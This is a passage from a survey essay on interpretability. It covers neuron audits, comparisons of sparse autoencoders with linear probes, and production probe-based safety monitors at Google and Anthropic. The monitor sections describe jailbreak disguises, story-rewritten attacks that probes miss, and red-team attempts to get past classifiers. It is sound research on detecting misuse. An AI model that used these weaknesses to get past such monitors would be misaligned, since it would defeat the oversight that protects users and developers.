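The essay's best-known number comes from a preliminary audit of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. In models of this type, a neuron's output is the product of two numbers and can be positive or negative, so the audit treats the positive and negative sides, called poles, separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with smaller related ones, and that another 7% or so have two related jobs. He doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%.

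He acknowledges that these shares depend on how many weak activations the audit includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He regards these as related to its main job, but a stricter judge might not. The tools can also make a neuron appear to have more jobs than it does. The Titanic neuron seemed to have unrelated jobs because the tool analyzed only earlier text, but in many of those cases the neuron was detecting that "boat" came next.

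The 90% is not comparable with the 1.7% that Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI reported for GPT-2 XL in 2023. There, GPT-4 wrote an explanation for each of 307,200 neurons, and the researchers tested how well each explanation predicted its neuron's activations. Explanations captured more than half of the variance for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%, according to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*. A neuron with an obvious main subject would have been left out of the 1.7% if its explanation captured only 40% of the variance. The new audit instead tests whether a pole has one main job, using better tools and a newer model. The newsletter thezvi, which praises the essay as good work, also says the two figures are not comparable.

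Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL gives a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times reports that he now estimates, from a random sample of 500, that about 70% of its neurons have one main meaning. The language model hasn't changed, so differences between GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B can't explain the rise from 1.7% to 70%. Sampling error can't explain it either, because it is only about plus or minus four percentage points. But the rise could come from better tools, an easier question, or both.

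Older studies found that many neurons are hard to interpret. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic scored the interpretability of neurons in their small model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0. Another study, *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, found that people could quickly form a clear hypothesis about 35% of neurons, or 60% after a change to the MLP's activation function.

### Tests after the essay, and the objections

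In November, Goodfire published more exact tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its neurons for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of those neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%, which supports Cammarata's emphasis on strong activations. The researchers also grouped each neuron's strong activations by which neurons caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had a single group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were "genuinely polysemantic".

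AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage. The judge was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text. Vague descriptions would score much lower, but random text is an easy comparison. If a neuron fires in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time, both when the neuron fires and when it doesn't, the judge will raise more than 50 false alarms for each correct detection. The researchers also used the descriptions to simulate a removed neuron's strong activations, which undid 73% of the restorable damage.

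Two groups outside Goodfire have reached compatible results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, ICML 2026) reported that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of features as SAE latents. This weakens one reason for training an SAE before tracing how a model reaches an answer. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reported that neurons added two unrelated concepts to the residual stream at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases sampled.

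The words "at once" allow for a neuron to have different meanings at different times. One of Shone and Dunlap's examples is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the word "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who studies the neuron's output would say it has one job, but someone who studies the texts that activate it would probably say two.

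Neel Nanda objects to this kind of flexibility. He called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. Leo Gao was also less excited than some of his OpenAI colleagues, judging by another observer's comment, quoted by thezvi.

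Nanda also worries that researchers may understand part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports. This would be a problem even if everyone agreed on the labels. A neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a dangerous plan when it fires together with one for socks, and correct labels for both wouldn't reveal the plan. Cammarata answers that understanding accumulates, because each neuron researchers explain limits the possible explanations of its neighbours. He calls the hope that this might be most of what the field needs "highly speculative".

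Readable neurons wouldn't make every SAE redundant, because the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 describe the residual stream, not an MLP. A silent neuron also wouldn't show that a concept is absent. Cammarata finds that larger models have narrower neurons, so a concept that one neuron covers in a small model may be spread over many in a large one, much as in feature splitting. He expects this to matter for deception in particular. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he calls "deception" a useful starting point but suspects that the behaviour has smaller components, which researchers will have to find by looking inside the model.

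## How features compare with simpler methods on practical tasks

A developer who needs to catch harmful requests will normally choose the cheapest method that catches enough of them. An SAE is worth adopting only if it does something a linear probe or a prompt can't, or does the same job noticeably better. The main comparisons used open models with at most 9 billion parameters, and most were unfavorable to SAEs.

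Most of the work an SAE requires comes before anyone uses it. A company would have to do that work itself for its own model, because no outsider will have trained and labelled a dictionary for it. A linear probe needs only some labelled examples and a short calculation.

The methods differ less in the compute they need to run. A JumpReLU latent depends only on its own encoder weights and threshold, so a detector that uses 20 latents needs about 20 times the arithmetic of a linear probe, which is still a tiny fraction of what the language model uses. A TopK SAE needs more compute because it has to calculate every latent to find the largest ones.

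A tool that needs more resources can still be worthwhile if it catches cases that a simpler one misses. A good comparison therefore also checks whether adding an SAE to the other tools improves results.

### DeepMind's search for harmful intent

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published mostly negative results about SAEs. They wanted a task that had a measurable answer, mattered to people outside interpretability and might suit SAEs, so they chose detecting harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They included prompts that differed in kind from the training data (out-of-distribution, or OOD, prompts).

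They expected SAEs to do well on these unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones (spurious correlations). A probe limited to a few clean concepts should be less likely to do this.

For training, the team combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. It added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with a harmful request, for example by asking it to play a character. It also made some harmless prompts look harmful. For example, "How many words are in the following text?" followed by a dangerous request is harmless because the model only has to count.

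The out-of-distribution (OOD) prompts came from other datasets and used different disguises. They included two jailbreaks absent from the training data, and harmless requests to repeat a text in capitals or list synonyms for its key words. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples and 3,850 OOD examples. Whether a prompt was labelled harmful did not depend on whether Gemma would refuse it.

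The team measured each detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 got 1.0 on the training and validation examples and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution prompts.

Single latents did much worse and could not fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents fitted it well and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but they were clearly worse than the linear probe on the out-of-distribution prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

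One possible explanation was that the SAEs had been trained on too little chat data. The Gemma Scope SAEs for the chat model had been trained on ordinary text formatted as user prompts, not on conversations that included the model's replies. Smith and colleagues trained new SAEs on chat data and fine-tuned the old ones on it. Both approaches helped about equally, but fine-tuning closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

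They then trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation, which let the probe use everything the SAE had kept. On familiar prompts, it scored only about 0.002 lower than a probe on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, it scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with a fine-tuned one. A drop from 0.999 to about 0.95 means that the probe ranks a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about one pair in 20, instead of one in 1,000. The SAE's reconstruction therefore lost some of the information that helps with unfamiliar prompts.

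One reader objected that the SAE probe started with a large disadvantage. Suppose a probe adds up 20 latents with weights *v*ᵢ. While those latents are active, each equals *w*ᵢ·*h* + *b*ᵢ, where *w*ᵢ is its row of encoder weights, so the total is

Σ*v*ᵢ*z*ᵢ = (Σ*v*ᵢ*w*ᵢ)·*h* + a constant

The SAE version is itself a linear probe, but it can only combine 20 fixed directions, while an ordinary probe can choose any direction. The SAE version could still perform better if those 20 directions were the right ones, as the team had hoped.

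The study has two other limits. The linear probe scored 0.999 on these prompts, which left an SAE almost no room to do better. The team also used SAE latents to find and remove accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples, which probably helped the linear probe too. Even so, a developer with the same task would have little reason to train an SAE just to run the detector.

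### What stronger baselines did to the SAE's advantage

Because a single task could be a poor match for SAEs, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested them on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page and whether one statement follows from another. They used Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B.

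For each task, the researchers found the latents whose average values differed most between the two groups of training examples, and trained a probe on the top 16 or 128. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, ranging from a linear probe to small neural networks, that used the raw activations.

They also imagined a practitioner who tries every method and keeps the one that scores best on validation data before using it on new data. If a linear probe scores 0.90 in validation and 0.89 on the final test, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87, the practitioner picks the SAE probe and gets the lower test score. If researchers chose the method by its test score instead, adding an SAE probe could never appear to hurt.

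With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues then made the tasks harder in ways they thought might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one answer much rarer than the other, and mislabelled up to half the training examples. On average, SAE probes did not meaningfully improve performance in any of these conditions.

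Sparse autoencoder features also did worse than linear probes when the test data was of a different kind from the training data. One latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUROC fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", did not indicate this limitation.

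Anthropic had reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones at detecting text related to biology. That study used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only its value at the last token. When they copied Anthropic's approach on 60 of their datasets, the share of tasks on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%.

Anthropic had treated the raw activations the same way as the latents, taking the highest value of each entry across the prompt. This makes sense for latents, which may each represent a concept, but much less for entries of the residual stream, which has no special axes. Kantamneni and colleagues used a better baseline that learns two lists of weights, *q* and *v*. For each token with activations *h*, *h*·*q* determines how much the token matters and *h*·*v* gives its score.

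For example, if three tokens have *h*·*q* values of 0, 3 and 0, they get weights of about 0.05, 0.91 and 0.05. If the tokens' scores are 1, 5 and −1, the weighted total is about 4.5, and nearly all of it comes from the middle token. With this baseline available, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash Kantamneni and Josh Engels describe a pattern in which several promising SAE results disappeared once they worked harder on the simpler alternative. They say they found this discouraging because they had wanted SAEs to do better. They also tested eight SAE designs released over about 14 months. The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

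A commenter argued that even a perfect SAE might do worse than ordinary probes in this comparison. The researchers used the same layer for every task, and the model may represent some concepts clearly only at other layers. A concept may also consist of hundreds of simpler ones, too many for a probe with 16 latents. In reply, one person agreed that the choice of layer could favour ordinary probes, but doubted that it made a big difference.

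Some results favour SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gallifant and others in which SAE classifiers outperformed baseline probes on safety-related datasets, although those probes used only one token. SAEs also reportedly did better in Rakuten's filter for personal data. But according to Smith and colleagues, Apollo Research found that linear probes outperformed SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

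### Steering

The standard ways for developers to change what a model writes are prompting and fine-tuning. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared these with SAEs and other methods that edit activations, using 500 concepts at each of two layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The concepts came from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope latents, so the SAE was supposed to have a latent for every concept.

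For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that contained it, and the other methods could learn from 144 examples. To test steering, the researchers gave the model ordinary instructions while trying to make it include the concept in its answers. Another language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any of them was zero. For example, ratings of 2, 1 and 1 give 3/(½ + 1 + 1) = 1.2.

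The benchmark also tested how well most of the methods could detect the concepts. These are averages over the two models and their layers:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the benchmark team's own method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
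| SAE latent chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

The SAE did poorly at detection partly because its latent was chosen by automatic label. Using labelled examples to choose the latent raised the SAE's score from 0.695 to 0.917, only slightly above a method that counts words. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels often describe particular words and miss more general ideas. Better labels might therefore improve detection, but choosing a latent that was better at detection didn't improve steering.

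The linear probe was among the best detectors but steered worse than the SAE, which shows how different the two tasks are. For example, an activation might have two entries, (*s* + *n*, *n*), where *s* is the strength of the concept and *n* is something unrelated. The weights (1, −1) detect the concept perfectly because the *n*s cancel. But adding (1, −1) to the activation raises *s* by 2 and also lowers *n* by 1. The difference between average activations would point along (1, 0), which changes only *s*, provided *n* has the same average in texts with and without the concept.

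Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, think AxBench's assessment of SAEs was too harsh. They labeled latents using the tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on Neuronpedia's labels. For example, a latent that was active mainly in posts tagged "baseball" got that label. After removing rare tags and latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site and chose a separate steering strength for each latent.

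With these latents, the SAE came close to the LoRA score from AxBench and matched it on several sites, but prompting was still better. The comparison with LoRA favors the SAE, because LoRA was scored on AxBench's concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the Stack Exchange concepts, perhaps because they were easier to understand, so LoRA might have improved too. The method also selects concepts that the SAE represents well, while a customer who wants to control a different concept needs a latent for it. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production than in research.

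Prompting doesn't always work best. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) tests whether a method can make a model answer in a chosen language, using 70 open-ended questions in each of 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answer is in the right language with how relevant it is. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the best method on Llama 3.1 8B was a plain difference between average activations, which scored 84.5 out of 100. English prompts scored 67.7. The SAE version, which used average latent values instead, scored 42.3.

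According to the survey, the 42.2-point gap should not be attributed entirely to the dictionary. The plain method used layer 20 and the SAE method used layer 25, and SAEs were available at only five layers. The settings are also in some doubt, because the benchmark's text gives 15 as the SAE's best strength, but the reported score is for strength 5. Reconstruction error is not a simple explanation, since the SAE method added the error back. The result supports choosing the plain method for this task, whatever the reason for the SAE's lower score.

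### Unlearning

Developers may also want a model to lose dangerous knowledge, such as facts that would help someone make a bioweapon. In 2024 Farrell and others tried to do this by fixing the values of related SAE latents, but Kantamneni and colleagues report that this worked less well than existing methods. The test used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders of the four answers, which was 172 of 1,273 questions for Gemma 2B and 522 for Gemma 2 2B. This excludes most lucky guesses, but it also leaves out some of what the model partly knows. Later methods suppress latents only when a prompt seems to concern the forbidden subject, or use the SAE to guide permanent changes to the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that these methods can't be ranked fairly because studies differ in their questions, their tests for retained knowledge and their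 attempts to restore what was lost.

### Finding faults in a dataset

SAEs did better when researchers used them to find out what a detector had learned. While preparing their training data, Smith and colleagues looked at the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, but every harmful example was an instruction, so a detector could have scored well just by detecting questions. The team doubts it would have noticed this with linear probes alone, unless someone had read through the data.

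Kantamneni and colleagues had similar success with a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent that responded mainly to full stops and other punctuation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end with a full stop, while the human ones often ended with a space. A probe trained on these data could therefore look like a good detector of AI writing but fail if someone removed the last character.

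Another latent exposed wrong labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It often responded to sentences that look ungrammatical but that CoLA labels as grammatical. When three language models judged 1,000 sentences, the majority disagreed with CoLA's label 25% of the time. On those sentences, the single latent agreed with the models more often than a linear probe trained on CoLA's labels did.

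These successes were not unique to SAEs. A linear probe also picked out sentences that CoLA had probably labelled wrongly. The researchers found the punctuation problem without an SAE by running a linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text, where it scored highest mostly on punctuation.

Kantamneni and Engels say the SAE still made the work considerably easier because Neuronpedia already had examples and labels for each latent. The SAE may also find patterns that a linear probe would miss. The probe combines everything it has learned into one direction, so a strong pattern can hide a weaker one that an SAE may show as a separate latent.

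The automatic labels for latents need checking. One latent identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

### Do SAEs suit discovery and probes suit detection?

Peng and colleagues argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) that the negative results on detection and steering, where a person chooses the concept in advance, don't count against what SAEs do best, which is discovering unknown concepts. A fairness auditor might look for unknown concepts that bias a model's answers, and a medical researcher for ones that predict patients' health. A linear probe can't start this kind of search by itself.

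The detection half of this division is well supported when labelled examples are available, and these can be cheap. In AxBench, each text written by GPT-4o-mini cost less than $0.00006, so all 144 training examples for a concept cost less than one cent. A developer who can describe a concept can therefore often get enough data to train a probe.

SAEs don't reliably outperform simpler methods when data are scarce, either. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study by Karvonen and others in which removing SAE latents worked better than other methods at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) when labelled data were scarce. But SAEs didn't improve Kantamneni and colleagues' own probes on average, even with very few training examples. Smith and colleagues also consider the regular-expression task somewhat niche, since an SAE can probably capture such a simple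 concept easily.

The evidence that SAEs help with discovery is weaker. The question-mark and punctuation examples both started with two labelled groups, and the SAE helped explain how they differed. This is useful, but it is easier than finding an unknown concept in a model without any labels. The researchers also did not measure how long the search would have taken with another method, such as asking a language model to compare the two groups of texts.

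One commenter on DeepMind's results compared SAEs to clustering, a family of older methods that group data without labels. These methods can give a useful first impression, but they often divide the data in inconvenient ways. The commenter thought a method trained on labelled examples would probably work better once the researcher has a specific hypothesis. This suggests that an engineer who finds a lead in a latent can then collect labelled examples and train a probe to detect the concept.

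Some problems fit neither half of the division. Another commenter, evidently the interpretability researcher Sam Marks, was more interested in concepts that people can name but can't isolate with data. For example, a model that tells people the truth and one that tells them what they already believe will give the same answer whenever those beliefs are correct. If the developer can't collect enough cases where the two differ, a probe meant to detect one behavior may detect the other.

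Marks and others tested SAE latents on a classifier of short biographies that relied partly on gender. They used the latents to find and remove the parts that concerned gender, without any labelled data that isolated it. One participant thought this showed an advantage that few other methods could offer, but he admitted that simply deleting words had also done well, so the test was easier than it had seemed. Another participant doubted that the problem would arise often if developers put as much effort into collecting data as into interpretability.

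An SAE is therefore a reasonable first choice when researchers don't know what to look for, but a probe is usually better at detecting a concept they have already identified. The evidence for starting with an SAE comes mainly from a few cases where researchers already had working ones. A team that would have to train its own should first check whether reading the data, or having a language model read it, would be enough.

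### Why DeepMind put SAE research lower

Smith and colleagues called their own results disheartening but said these alone would not have changed the team's plans. The team changed them because similar results also came from Kantamneni and colleagues on detection, Wu and colleagues on steering, and Farrell and colleagues on unlearning. The team reasoned that if SAEs were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing tasks on which they beat other methods.

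The team judged SAEs by their practical usefulness because it could not check them against a model's true concepts. It decided that if SAEs would eventually help with ambitious goals, such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. Even coming close to a good alternative in a different way would have been enough to justify more work.

The team therefore gave basic SAE research lower priority and planned to study differences between models, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. It suspected that the field had invested too much in SAEs, though it did not tell others to stop. It also wanted future work to focus less on improving reconstruction and more on the faults that make SAEs fail at practical tasks.

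The researchers gave three possible explanations for the failure and suspected that several were partly right. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that Gemma uses, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled. Gemma may use such concepts, but the SAE's dictionary may omit or distort them. Or the dictionary may represent accidental patterns as clearly as useful ones, so restricting a probe to a few latents wouldn't stop it from learning the accidental ones. Better SAE training might fix a distorted dictionary, but it wouldn't help if Gemma has no such concepts.

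The reader who had objected to the SAE's disadvantage suggested that a fairer test would be whether latents can predict what Gemma does next, such as whether it will refuse. Gemma may represent harm slightly differently from how the datasets define it. If so, an SAE that described the model correctly would still lose to a probe trained on the datasets' labels. DeepMind's experiment could not settle this, because its labels did not take refusals into account. If the objection is right, SAEs could still be useful for understanding the model, but a company that wants to enforce its own definition of harm would still need a probe.

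Marks accepted that SAEs had disappointed people who hoped for a complete and accurate list of everything a model represents, though he had never expected one. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough and incomplete understanding should already be useful now. DeepMind's team applied a similar standard, but Marks was more hopeful that current SAEs could meet it on the right problems.

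In December 2025 Nanda argued more broadly that interpretability should be judged by its practical results. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2 the same month. The release is consistent with the March post, in which the team said it would keep SAEs in its toolkit and was especially excited about using them to investigate puzzling failures. The scale of the release is harder to reconcile with the team's suspicion that the field was already putting too many resources into SAEs.

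## Monitoring live traffic with internal readings

A detector that does well on a balanced test can still be wrong about most of the messages it flags on a live service, because very few real messages are harmful. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful. A probe with 90% recall catches 900 of them. If it also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other 999,000, it flags 9,990 harmless messages, so only about 8% of its 10,890 flags are correct.

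A company that blocked every flagged message would block 11 harmless messages for each harmful one. So a probe that takes little compute usually serves as a first stage, and a classifier that takes more compute checks the messages it flags. If the classifier confirms 95% of the 900 harmful messages the probe caught and clears 98% of the false alarms, 855 harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones remain flagged. That makes 81% of the remaining flags correct, and the classifier has processed only 1.1% of the traffic.

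The second stage can't recover the 100 harmful messages that the probe missed. It also helps much less if it tends to make the same mistakes as the probe.

### From activations to a flag

A live monitor starts by copying activations the model already computes as it processes a prompt or writes an answer. A separate guard model has to process the same text again. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) reported that the main model needed 6.5 to 7.0 GB of GPU memory with a probe attached, while the main model and a separate guard model together needed 8.0 to 22.8 GB, depending on the guard's size.

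The monitor then scores each token with the weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b*. This score is the token's logit, which a sigmoid turns into a probability. A positive logit means "more likely harmful than not". *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

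Next, the monitor has to turn many token scores into one. Averaging them is simplest, but a short harmful request in a long document barely changes the average. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tried an exponential moving average, which adds half of the newest score to half of the previous average. They used the highest value this average reached as the score for the whole text.

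Suppose harmless tokens score 0.1 and suspicious ones 0.9. After two harmless tokens, the moving average is 0.075. One suspicious token raises it to 0.49, a second to 0.69 and a third to 0.80. With a threshold of 0.75, one suspicious token doesn't trigger the monitor, but three in a row do. The ordinary average of a 1,000-token document containing only those three suspicious tokens would be 0.102, compared with 0.1 without them.

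The Anthropic researchers trained both kinds of probe the same way, to detect prompts about biological weapons, and changed only how they combined the scores. The version with ordinary averages did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested. The version with moving averages performed between two classifiers that take about 2% and 9% as much compute to run as the main model.

The threshold determines how much traffic goes to the second stage, and therefore most of the cost. If the probe costs *c*₁, the second classifier costs *c*₂ and a fraction *f* of the traffic reaches it, the total is *c*₁ + *fc*₂. Anthropic kept its real costs confidential but used 0.1% of the main model's cost as an illustrative figure for a probe. If the second classifier costs 25% as much as the main model and receives 5% of the traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25%, or 1.35% of the main model's cost,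 compared with 25% for running that classifier on all traffic.

In the 2025 tests, adding a first stage that needs little compute cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. Some two-stage systems did slightly better than the second-stage classifier alone, which the researchers attributed to the two stages making different mistakes. The researchers had not yet tested the probes against people trying to defeat them.

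### Gemini and million-token prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of the probes compared in the paper used an SAE. Several of the researchers had worked on the earlier studies in which SAEs gave disappointing results. Engels co-led the study of 113 tasks, and Kramár, Nanda and two others co-wrote DeepMind's experiment on harmful intent.

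Cybersecurity is a difficult subject for a monitor because harmful requests closely resemble legitimate ones. One harmless test prompt was a question about how attackers had exploited a software flaw in the 2017 Equifax breach. When choosing thresholds, the team weighted the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the missed-attack rate. They gave false alarms on harmless security questions less weight than missed attacks because they considered it acceptable to flag such questions occasionally.

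The main difficulty was that Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, but the team wanted to train its probes on short ones. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the chips' memory.

The team started from Kantamneni and colleagues' attention probe, in which a token's weight grows exponentially with a learned relevance score. Suppose one harmful token has a score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. Since *e*⁸ is about 2,981, the harmful token gets 75% of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only 0.3% in a prompt of a million.

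Using only the highest-scoring tokens, a design the team called MultiMax, avoids this dilution. But a longer prompt also has more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident, so MultiMax probes raised more false alarms. As a compromise, the team selected a design for further tests that computes an attention-weighted average within every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest of these averages.

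| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| Selected probe (ten-token windows) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
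| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe would have looked usable in a test on short prompts, but it missed almost every attack in long prompts. The selected probe fixed most of this problem without any long training examples. It still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues write in a caption in the paper that the probes perform better than language models at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. The main results support the cost claim, but Flash had a lower weighted error than any of the probes. Elsewhere, they call the performance "comparable", which fits the results better, particularly as the error bars are wide.

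The team also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to test about 2,500 probe designs. The best had a weighted error of 2.53%, which was not significantly different from the selected probe's. AlphaEvolve independently produced a design similar to MultiMax.

The best results came from combining a probe with a language model. The team kept the probe's classification when its score fell below a low threshold or above a high one, and sent the remaining prompts to Flash. With about 8% of prompts going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. Most of the error bars overlapped here too, so the gain in accuracy is less certain than the saving.

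According to the paper, this work informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in public versions of Gemini. A separate Google team, Gemini Introspection, added them to the live service. The main text doesn't give the deployed probes' design or threshold, or how often they flag a message. The experiments covered only prompts, so they don't show how well a probe would detect harm partway through an answer.

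### Anthropic's two-stage classifiers

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers were separate language models that checked prompts and answers for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They blocked most attempts to get around Claude's safety training but increased computation by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. The new version uses one classifier that judges an answer together with its prompt, and a linear probe to determine when to run it.

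Hoagy Cunningham, who led the 2023 study of SAEs on the Pythia models, is first author on both Anthropic papers on these probes. Although Anthropic's 2024 result favoured SAE probes, the system it published in 2026 uses an ordinary linear probe on activations from all of Claude's layers.

The probe has to score an answer while Claude is writing it, but each training label covers a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one later becomes harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that paragraph, because one of its two appearances is labelled "harmful".

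To avoid this, the researchers averaged the logits over windows of 16 tokens and weighted each window's share of the training loss by the exponential of its average. If a harmful exchange has two windows with averages of −4 and 3, their weights are about 0.001 and 0.999, so training hardly penalises the probe for treating the first window as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same rule puts most of the penalty on the window that looks most harmful, which is useful because a single flag can stop an answer. On live traffic, the probe uses a moving average instead of windows because it then stores only one number between tokens.

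The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people Anthropic had asked to get past its safeguards. The probe did nearly as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged harmless scientific questions more often. Its scores also agreed less closely with that classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe and the classifier worked better than using either alone.

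The final system therefore keeps the probe's score after calling in the classifier:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

If the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −4, the result is −0.7. With a threshold of zero, the answer would continue.

Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the classifier, and the system refused 0.05% of all traffic, so more than 99% of the probe's flags did not lead to a refusal. Without the second stage, Claude would have refused every exchange the probe flagged, or about one in 18.

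Most of the benefit was a reduction in computing. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems by the computing they add, with the previous generation set at 100. Judging answers together with prompts raised the figure to 150. Putting a smaller classifier in front, along with newer models and more efficient software, lowered it to 27.8. Replacing that smaller classifier with a probe, and adding the probe's score to the final judgment, lowered it to 3.5. Anthropic estimates that applying the final system to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic would add roughly 1% to the computing required.

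The improvement in refusals is less clear. Anthropic announced an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from its original 2025 paper. The newer paper gives 0.073% for the previous generation, which makes the drop about a third. The two-stage system without a probe had an even lower refusal rate of 0.036%.

The evidence on security is also limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 on the two-stage system without a probe. At the two-stage system's rate, they would have found about 1.7 in 198,000 attempts, so the difference could easily be chance.

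The paper calls the December run a "shadow deployment", which usually means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. Later reports indicate that probes became part of enforcement. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse in real time as Claude wrote its answers, and was expanding its ability to block malicious traffic. In July the security company NeuralTrust wrote that the cyber safeguards of Claude Opus 5 include a probe on all traffic, followed by a language-model classifier. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, also lists probes among that model's protections against cyber misuse. The last two accounts are second-hand but fit the design Anthropic published.

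### Rakuten's filter for personal data

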